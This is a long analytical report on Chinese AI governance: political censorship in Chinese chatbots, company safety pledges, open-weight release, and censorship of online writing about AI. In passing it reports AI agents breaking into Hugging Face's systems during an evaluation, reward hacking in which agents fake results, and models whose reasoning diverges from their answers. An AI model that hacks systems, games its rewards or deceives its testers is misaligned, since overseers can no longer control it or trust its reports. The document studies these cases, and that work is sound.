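Pan and Xu's study is the best comparison of Chinese and foreign models so far, and gives a better idea of how common compliance is than a handful of prompts can. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, in 100 separate conversations for most models. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 per cent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

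Besides refusing some questions, models sometimes gave false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the foreign range, so high refusal rates don't always accompany high inaccuracy rates.

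Pan and Xu checked whether something other than regulation could explain the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese training data fully explained it, switching to English should have removed most of the gap, but the difference between languages was much smaller. If Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive questions about China, but the gap shrank on those questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures took effect. But Pan and Xu say their study can't prove the measures caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness.

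Foreign models are also an imperfect baseline. Fortune (2026) reported research suggesting that China's controlled information system affects models built elsewhere through their training data, though the research offered no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. If foreign models are affected, comparing their answers with those of Chinese models would understate the total effect of Chinese censorship on AI.

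DeepSeek's models became stricter over a few months. The non-profit SpeechMap put 50 China-sensitive questions to successive versions and used an AI model to grade the replies. In Chinese, the share of complete answers fell from 52 per cent for V3, released in December 2024, to 30 per cent for R1 in January 2025 and 2 per cent for R1-0528 that May, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. Most of the other replies were evasions, often in Party slogans, rather than refusals. R1-0528 stayed fairly open in English. China Media Project thinks DeepSeek's sudden fame brought closer government attention, which fits the timing, but the data don't establish why the answers changed.

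Companies censor chatbots both with filters on their own websites and in the models themselves. Foreigners who download open-weight models run them without the filters or the weekly keyword updates. In August 2025, after police beat protesters in the city of Jiangyou, China Media Project typed "Jiangyou police" into several companies' chatbots. DeepSeek's began to write about the protests, then the whole answer vanished, which suggests that a filter reacted to text the chatbot had already written. Users could get round some of the filters by writing "soy sauce", which sounds like the city's name in Chinese.

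Downloading a model removes only some of its censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output, so at least some of the censorship must come from training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many cases in which the model's reasoning didn't match its final answer, especially on the Chinese government or on mobilising people. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen3 that repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

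In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models refused far more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Whether a request would help people organise affected their refusals more than whether it was for or against the government. They refused requests to help people organise more often even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had also found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The models were less selective than those censors, as they also refused some criticism that would not help anyone organise.

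All these tests were designed around politically sensitive subjects, so they don't show how Chinese chatbots talk about AI risk itself. Nothing in the 31 risks forbids discussing loss of control, and official texts contain plenty of material on it that a model could repeat. Chatbots would probably be more likely to refuse or evade questions that touch on politics, such as whether the Party's AI plans are reckless, or requests for help with a petition against a data centre. This would be easy to test, and the results would matter because a growing number of Chinese people may first hear about the dangers of AI from a chatbot.

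### Whether Chinese and Western "AI safety" are converging

Sheehan's 2024 evidence for a shift in Chinese views came partly from scientists. In 2021, Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory and has briefed the Politburo, co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would by default end in catastrophe. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a later article by Sheehan, found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese roadmap for standards. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) drew on the pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among Chinese and American developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

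Colville, writing for China Media Project, thinks they have been misled by a shared word. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the generative AI standard, so he takes the standard as a fair guide to what the companies meant by anquan. Under that standard, a model that accurately describes Taiwan's democratisation may be unsafe. He adds that some Western researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in its own right. In their view, complying with the Chinese rules could make a model more dangerous.

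Colville's evidence about the standard is strong, but it supports weaker conclusions about the pledge. A company can help write content tests because it needs permission to launch, and sign a pledge about testing because it worries about its models or wants to appear to. The same firm's name on both documents doesn't show that the word means the same thing in each. The companies' actions since then would be better evidence.

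A change between the two versions of the generative AI rules supports Colville's view more than anything in the pledge does. The 2024 document told companies to watch for long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such clause. The old clause had no test or pass mark, and TC260 had since moved the subject to its AI Safety Governance Framework, so the drafters may have removed the clause only to tidy the document. Even so, the current standard gives companies preparing to file detailed instructions on heroic martyrs but none on self-replication.

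Much of the dispute arises because Sheehan's claim is about what Chinese experts and officials worry about, while Colville's best evidence is about what companies have to prove before launch. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) even introduced an interview with Sheehan by saying that officials were coming to terms with AI's "existential capabilities".

Clark's sentence is true if it means that China's concerns include Anthropic's, but China also has other concerns and different priorities. The remaining disagreement is about values, so more research won't resolve it. A Chinese regulator and an American safety researcher could agree on how to test whether a model resists shutdown and still give opposite grades to its answer about Tiananmen.

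### Whether content compliance helps or displaces other safety work

To comply with the political content rules, a company needs trained labellers, weekly updates to its keyword list, monthly updates to its test questions and staff to monitor the service. It can't legally launch without the filing. It faces no comparable deadline to test for loss of control. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the standard, said in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most managers with a small safety team and a launch date would do the political tests first.

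That's an argument from incentives, though, and there don't seem to be public figures on how Chinese companies divide their safety budgets. It also assumes that the work serves no other purpose, which is only partly true. The generative AI standard requires companies to look for hidden back doors, audit their code, watch for attacks through user input and test again after major updates, all of which would help protect against hackers.

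Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes the best case that China's mandatory registration and testing can be reused for AI safety. Regulators first built these tools to protect their control of information, and have since used them for labels on AI-generated content, strict rules on companion chatbots and early safeguards on agents. The CAC already receives test results from hundreds of services, whereas an American agency that wanted to test every major model before release would first have to get the legal power, find the staff and persuade the companies.

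CAICT's work shows how content checks can lead to other kinds of testing. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI no longer thinks its benchmark has narrowed towards hallucination, after finding that he had overlooked the tests of coding models. In a separate test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and found sensitive categories in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". The test was meant to police content, but people who can check a model's reasoning for forbidden subjects could also check it for signs that the model is planning to deceive its testers.

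The test questions are much harder to reuse, because the standard mostly checks single answers to single questions. Testing for loss of control requires giving the model tools and a task, then watching what it does over many steps.

A high refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model's safeguards work. Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models weren't the hardest to trick into answering. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. It then tested models with 50 accurate claims critical of China. The results suggested that part of two Chinese laboratories' apparent caution came from political censorship rather than safety training.

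The institutions therefore look more useful for catastrophic risks than the tests they currently run. The CAC could add a self-replication test to the filing without building a new agency, though it would need experts who can run it. The test could still come too late, because companies file before public launch and a dangerous model could do damage before its developer has sent the CAC anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation.

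## What Chinese AI companies say and do about risk

In the 2010s, Chinese technology companies discussed AI risk mostly in terms of principles, and their founders were mostly reassuring. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, told a conference in Guiyang in May 2018 that the highest principle of AI was to be safe and controllable. That September, Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, which owns WeChat, said that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, which Tencent shortened to ARCC. Neither man promised any particular test. "Controllable" was already a common word in Chinese technology policy.

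In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which American technology companies had founded to discuss AI's effects on society. Baidu left in 2020. The stated reason was financial, but US-China relations were also worsening, so the departure is poor evidence of Baidu's views on AI risk.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, shared a stage with Elon Musk in Shanghai in August 2019. Musk warned that machines would become far cleverer than people. Ma replied that he didn't believe machines could control people, and said he looked forward to shorter working weeks. So a Chinese founder could discuss superintelligence publicly at that time.

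### The commitments of December 2024

AI Safety in China reported that 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary promises on 24 December 2024. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and two state telecoms groups. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took part through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, wasn't among them.

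In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promised to:

- appoint a leader and a team for safety, and manage risks throughout development and use
- have specialists attack their models in tests before each release or update
- protect training data from poisoning and users' data from leaks
- monitor their hardware and software for weaknesses
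- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
- research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots

The promise about testing doesn't require companies to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, break into a network or copy itself. For large models, companies are to give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could satisfy this by checking that its chatbot gives sound medical advice. Companies also promised to set "realistic" baselines for risk, but each company decides what is realistic.

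CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, presented a revised text in Shanghai in July 2025, this time on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to CAICT, the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) also drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements. Its sixth promise is now to assess the misuse of AI and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Misuse is easier to test for, so the change may have made the promise more practical. But it also removed the only words in the pledge that came close to mentioning loss of control, two months before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its own framework.

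There is little evidence that companies kept their promises. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and referred them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. A critic of that article objected that the July text only set out future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the original pledge. The critic may be right about the July text, since CAICT published it without a list of signatories. But a company's description of its own safety team is weak evidence unless outsiders can check it, and no independent audit of these disclosures seems to be public.

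The commitments could still foreshadow regulation. Singer found a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when working groups in the same alliance drafted recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that later informed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the vague baselines of 2024 could become numerical limits in a standard, as happened with political content.

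### Seoul and Shanghai

Zhipu had already made a stricter promise. In May 2024 it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as the South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024) reported. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. By early 2025, AI Safety in China counted three Chinese signatories.

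The Seoul and Chinese commitments are worded so similarly in places that Singer thinks the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text. The most important difference is that the Seoul signatories have to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Singer thinks the Chinese commitments lack such red lines because the government wanted AI to boost growth and was trying to show that its earlier crackdown on technology companies was over.

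Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in July 2025, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The framework and tests covered seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. Some of the tested models crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red line.

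| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made them | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | 17 Chinese companies | A laboratory and a research group |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets thresholds for severe risks | Each company sets "realistic" baselines | Yellow and red lines for specific dangers |
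| If a model exceeds them | Don't develop or deploy it unless the risk can be reduced | Not specified | Yellow: more safeguards and limited release; red: suspend development or deployment |
| What signatories publish | A safety framework | Safety measures, and the model's abilities and limits | The framework and the test results |

The Shanghai framework is the most specific of the three, but it is not binding on any company. It does use methods that foreign specialists could recognise, including testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, as AI Frontiers noted.

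None of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled the commitments by the second half of 2025, according to the same article, which called compliance elsewhere "patchy". The podcast host Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, also found that Chinese signatories had never published frontier risk frameworks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he guesses that this is because Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, and a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

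His guess fits the fact that the one detailed framework came from a state-backed laboratory, but it doesn't fully excuse the signatories. Zhipu knew how Chinese regulation worked when it signed at Seoul, and it could have published a framework that repeated official rules and added its own tests for hacking and biological weapons.

Companies in other countries have made more written safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But some of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Lacking a framework is still a failing, but it separates Chinese companies from American ones less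 sharply than it did in 2024.

### Grades and test results

Seven reviewers graded nine companies for that index in July 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F. None of the three had published a safety framework. The reviewers described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks. But they credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and with some preparation for incidents.

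Anthropic got the best grade, which was only a C+. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek. All three Chinese companies got an F for "existential safety", as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

The index partly measures how willing companies are to join international discussions of catastrophic risk. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey, which Z.ai did and the other two Chinese companies didn't. A company that tested carefully but reported the results only to its regulator would score badly. So the grades are good evidence that Chinese companies publish little, but weaker evidence of how much they test.

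The Cognitive Revolution reports that five of the ten Chinese companies it considered publish safety evaluations. Labenz, whose podcast Anthropic sponsors, says that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference, and that other American companies are much closer to the Chinese ones. He cites Concordia's data and the American testing group FAR.AI, which found that Google's and xAI's models were easier to trick than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that Chinese models were easier still.

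CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and only one "controllable", the best rating, according to ChinAI. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety benchmark to deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This partly answers the complaint that Chinese tests ignore such behaviour, though a benchmark affects companies only if they run it and fix the problems it reveals.

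Concordia's risk monitor is the most useful record of change over time, because it applies the same tests to Chinese and foreign models. It scores models on what they can do and on how well their safeguards work. A capable model with weak safeguards therefore gets a high risk index. The rise in the highest index on record over about a year, as given in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, was:

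| Danger | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological weapons | 38% |
| Hacking | 31% |
| Chemical weapons | 17% |

These figures, from late 2025, track the riskiest model in each field, so a single careless release could raise a figure even while most developers improved. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some fields, which suggests that their developers had strengthened the safeguards.

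Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The monitor also covers foreign models, so this finding isn't only about Chinese companies. In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitor in July, so changes in measurement might explain part of the rise.

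### GLM-5.3, Kimi and ByteDance's new department

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai took the clearest precaution by a Chinese company so far. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to improve at security work. During the delay, it tested and strengthened its controls with security partners it had vetted. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

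*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no planned end to the restriction. Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks, which gives defenders a head start and the company a chance to find flaws in its safeguards. Once the weights are public, Z.ai can't take them back if someone finds a flaw later.

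Still, Z.ai delayed a product in a very competitive market because of what it could do, not because of political content. The reviewers who called the company passive in July had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they couldn't take the delay into account. A single delay doesn't amount to a policy. A published rule with test-score thresholds for delaying or cancelling a release would be much stronger evidence.

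Moonshot's Kimi now also limits help with cyberattacks, Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026. Skilled users who run the published weights can get round these limits, as they can with any open-weight model. The newsletter also described work at DeepSeek on "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix this, since customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, but the same behaviour also worries people who study loss of control.

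In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. TechNode lists the department's work as finding, generating, cleaning and grading data for ByteDance's models, and mentions nothing about dangerous capabilities. A team that controls training data can still do a lot for safety, for example by removing instructions for making pathogens, but Wang's background suggests a focus on content moderation. The department's rank shows that ByteDance considers this work important, but it is weak evidence that the company is concerned about catastrophe.

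### Whether to release the strongest models

Chinese developers turned to open-weight models partly because they were behind. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, many of them built on Llama, which the American company Meta had released openly. Open release later became a way around the shortage of advanced chips. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American. But it still planned to publish the weights within the month, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

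*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Open models help China's reputation too, since Alibaba's Qwen has put Chinese technology into workflows around the world while American companies keep even their older models closed, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes. Both benefits are reasons to want open weights regardless of how safe they are.

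The safety argument for open-weight models is that defenders can inspect, adapt and use them without permission. The best example is Hugging Face's response after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful, The Straits Times reported. This is a real advantage that critics of open weights need to address. Vetted access to closed models is one possible answer, but defenders would need to get it within hours of an attack.

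The argument against releasing model weights openly is that attackers get the same model, and that release is permanent. This argument grows stronger as models improve. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its release. This suggests that limits may now be necessary. Some critics have broader objections. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, and his complaint seems to be more about the economic and political order than about hacking.

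Chinese officials and researchers often reply that the danger comes from the service rather than the model. Few individuals can run a model with trillions of parameters at home, so a regulator can concentrate on the businesses that offer it. Labenz thinks Americans dismiss this argument too quickly, but he also sees a serious gap in it, because no other government has as much control as China's. Chinese authorities could press cloud companies to remove a dangerous model, and perhaps find an illegal copy from its electricity use. China could therefore partly undo a release at home, but the release would be permanent everywhere else. This matters most for biological weapons, because an epidemic that began abroad could reach China.

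The government hasn't settled whether companies should keep releasing their models openly. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, and officials evidently found the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That month, however, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), laboratory leaders nevertheless told visitors that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories might not have known about the planned restriction, that officials might disagree, or that the restriction might be narrow.

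Cheung and Wang expect a system of tiers, with basic models free to all, a security review for frontier models, and the most sensitive ones confined to China. By late October 2026 China had introduced new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". A review before release would close part of the gap in the filing rules, which don't cover a developer that only publishes weights. But if the reviewers' purpose is to keep China's best technology from rivals, they could confine a harmless model to China and approve a dangerous one that isn't very advanced.

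### Why founders rarely warn in public

Chinese AI founders rarely warn that their products could end in disaster, as American AI executives often do. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, almost never gives interviews. When asked why he builds humanoids, Wang Xingxing of the robot company Unitree says every time that it makes money.

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) attributes this mainly to fear. Jack Ma largely vanished from public life for about five years after criticising financial regulators in 2020. More recently, while investigating the sale of Manus, an AI agent company, to Meta, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving China. They then blocked the deal. Other business leaders have disappeared into custody. In Wang's account, founders have learned that the state decides what AI is for and whose values it serves.

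The examples are strong evidence that a founder who crosses the government can lose a great deal, but weaker evidence that talking about AI risk is dangerous. Ma was punished for a speech on finance, and the Manus case was about selling a company to foreigners. Neither case was about warning that AI might escape human control. Xi himself has said people must prevent that, so a founder could safely say the same.

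But American executives usually go further and say how fast the industry should move, what governments should do and how society should share the proceeds. A Chinese founder who called for a slowdown would be criticising a national plan to lead the world in AI, and would have good reason to fear what happened to Ma. Political caution therefore better explains why Chinese founders don't make such proposals than why so few of them discuss the technical danger.

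Commercial pressure also helps explain why Chinese companies say less about catastrophic risk than American ones. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese users pay little for text chatbots, so laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad. Warning that a product might be catastrophic may not help to sell it. But American companies have customers too, and their executives still issue warnings, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

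Beliefs about artificial general intelligence also differ. Laboratory staff told Graylin that they see it as a system "smart enough to do human work", and as one of several long-term goals. That gives them less reason to fear extinction than people who expect a mind far beyond ours. Leading figures do discuss AI that improves itself. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, told a Beijing meeting in January 2026 that this was already happening, but gradually, and pointed to an American coding tool that had written most of its own code. At the same meeting, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, described models that learn by themselves as a research direction. Both men treated self-improvement mainly as a goal. Eight months later, TC260 warned that self-improvement might outpace human control.

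Limited computing power could make founders both less worried and less careful. Leading founders think China is about two years behind the United States, according to Cheung and Wang, so they may expect American companies to face the worst dangers first. Several people told Graylin that American export controls make safety worse, because a laboratory short of chips will cut testing before it cuts training. This is plausible, but a company that wants more chips would also have a reason to say it. Even a company short of chips could publish a safety framework or wait two weeks to release a model, because both take almost no computing power.

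Private conversations suggest that many people in Chinese AI companies aren't hiding a strong belief in catastrophe. If fear were the main reason for the silence, founders and their staff should sound more worried when nobody will quote them by name. Graylin's unnamed contacts didn't sound more worried. They treated safety mostly as a matter of following government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Labenz also promised his contacts anonymity, and a professor who had published extensively on AI safety told him that colleagues didn't discuss their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. Fear could still have shaped some of these conversations, because people may not speak freely to a foreign visitor.

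The companies' views on risk may be changing, since Z.ai and Moonshot introduced most of their precautions in the second half of 2026, after models had become good at hacking. According to The Cognitive Revolution, one Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads the American debate on AI safety every day and writes a report on it, so its managers are well informed about the warnings even though they don't make them themselves.

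## How news and comment about AI are controlled

Chinese censors delete some writing about AI, but most known cases involve state surveillance, censorship or China's isolation from foreign technology. Propaganda directives, which tell media or platforms how to cover, limit or delete a subject, are unpublished, and outsiders see only those that leak. No directive against discussing catastrophic AI risk has come to light, but one could exist.

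Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou writes an essay arguing that the government's drive to put AI into every industry is reckless, because China can't yet properly test whether models deceive their testers. She doesn't name any leaders or call for a protest. She offers the essay to a commercial news site and plans to post it on her own WeChat account if the editor rejects it.

### Getting the essay published

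The editor of a Chinese website may not have the right to publish an essay that calls government policy on AI "reckless". Under Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rules that took effect in 2017, a site needs a licence to publish news, which includes comment on politics, the economy and other public affairs. Privately owned sites can't gather and edit such news themselves. The editor could treat the essay as technology coverage, but a careful editor would still cut "reckless" because it is a judgment on government policy.

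Posts on WeChat don't go through an editor, but they are still checked. Observers used to think that the authorities inspected traditional media before publication and dealt with new media only afterwards, and fairly mildly. ChinaFile's *‘Personal Media’ in China Takes a Hit From Pre-Publication Censorship* (2015) reported that this was already becoming less true, and described control of new media as running "from start to finish".

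The engineer can't hide her identity from the platform either. Freedom House reported that the cybersecurity law of June 2017 made real-name registration a legal requirement and gave companies more censorship duties. Rules from November 2018 require companies that run any service where people can express opinions to assess their own safety measures, according to AppInChina's translation, *Security of Internet services with social capabilities* (2018). These measures include content reviewers, identity checks and logs of when, from which address and on what hardware people posted.

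Private technology companies censor posts between users in China, as Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship*. These posts stay inside the country, so they will probably never reach the Great Firewall, the filtering system at China's digital border. The companies are liable for what users post, as Citizen Lab's *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (2015) notes. They have a good reason to delete an essay when in doubt, because leaving up a dangerous one puts their business at risk and deleting a harmless one only annoys its writer.

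Software usually makes the first check. Nathan Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) describes systems that scan text, photos and videos as people post them, and pass unclear cases to human reviewers. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and not a neutral source, but people who have worked inside the system give similar accounts. A former employee of a mainland platform told Radio Free Asia that platforms turn an official order into keywords, instructions for reviewers or a special clean-up (*乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节*, 2026).

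Words such as "AI" and "deceive" are unlikely to trigger a filter, since TC260's own framework uses them. Leaders' names are riskier. The same former employee said that news media can usually print a leader's name only when reprinting an official text in full. If WeChat's filters work similarly, the engineer could get into more trouble by quoting Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control, although it is her best support.

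A human reviewer has so much material to check that they may not have time to work out whether a sentence in the essay about machines disobeying orders is really about politics. Under an industry rule, short-video platforms should have one reviewer for every thousand new videos, which could mean more than 10,000 reviewers on a single platform, according to RADII's *Shamanic Rituals and Shaking Shoes*.

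Filters also miss things. The more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its filters, which Law says scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". People also invent puns and euphemisms faster than the software learns them. Lopez, in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China’s Ethnic Unity Law*, thinks AI is worse at policing speech than many people assume, partly because the models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. The leadership seems more optimistic. Xi led a Politburo study session on governing the internet in November 2025, and CSET concluded from the official summary that he sees AI as more of a help than a threat to Party control online.

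### After the essay goes online

Even after an essay is published, its popularity can lead censors to remove it. *CDT 2025 Year-End Roundup* (2026), from China Digital Times, a California website that archives deleted Chinese posts, reports that censors once concentrated on dissent but now remove anything that might lead to discussion they can't control, including analysis and explanation. An essay on AI testing would probably stay online if it had two hundred readers, but the same essay might be removed if it had two million.

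WeChat can then delete the essay and suspend her account. It may also keep a file on the case. A scholar who studies content review told Radio Free Asia that platforms record the account, the number of views, how far a post spread and what they did about it. WeChat may also block the essay if she shares it privately. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing long life and organ transplants. Law recounts that a WeChat user then joked to a colleague about "immortality". The message disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

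An essay deleted from WeChat might stay up on another site, so one deletion is poor evidence of a national ban. Chinese social media sites have far more freedom over how they censor than scholars used to think, though not over what they censor, according to *A randomized experimental study of censorship in China*. Companies' lists of censored keywords also overlap very little, which suggests that companies get general instructions and work out the details themselves.

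The engineer may never learn which sentence caused the problem. The July 2026 digest from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, HRIC (2026), mentions a WeChat blogger who could find no logic in how an automated system had rejected comments. It also reports that Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary. When even the Party's youth wing can break the rules by accident, most writers will avoid anything they think might be blocked. In her next essay, the engineer might keep the passage about deceptive models and drop the one about government policy.

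Self-censorship rarely leaves any evidence, but Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, left some in a blog post of 13 September 2026. He wrote that AI might lead to communism, with far better living standards, or to a world like the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few companies control most resources. After describing communism, he added, "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise", as translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

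He then carried on with the frightening half, writing that AI would probably match his own programming within a year and comparing letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. The post was still online five days later. Liu seems to have been much more nervous about discussing communism than about discussing AI's dangers, though it probably helped that he was angry at an American company.

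### What leaked orders look like

The most detailed orders are those sent to LeTV, a video platform. China Digital Times has published 718 directives that the company received between 2 March 2017 and 10 March 2020. According to Radio Free Asia, LeTV had to delete, filter or restrict specified material, and its reviewers had to report back at set times. In their reports, they counted "deletions" of material already online separately from "filtering", which stopped material before publication. Under some directives, they also had to send samples, screenshots and information about who had posted the material.

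The orders could be very specific. They divided material about Xi into categories, including his relatives, discussion of senior appointments, foreign articles, and veiled references to him in posts about social issues. A directive of 1 January 2019 requested the number of items LeTV had deleted or filtered that told people in Xinjiang how to get round the firewall. Other directives covered the Hong Kong protests, a film star's tax case and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about the new coronavirus.

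Radio Free Asia's list of subjects in the archive doesn't include AI, but the list draws on selected directives, so the 718 could still include one about AI. Even if none did, that would be weak evidence about today's debate, because LeTV showed videos rather than essays and the archive ends more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The category for veiled references could still cover a post about AI. For example, a joke about an old machine that refuses to be switched off might count if the reviewer thought the machine stood for a particular person.

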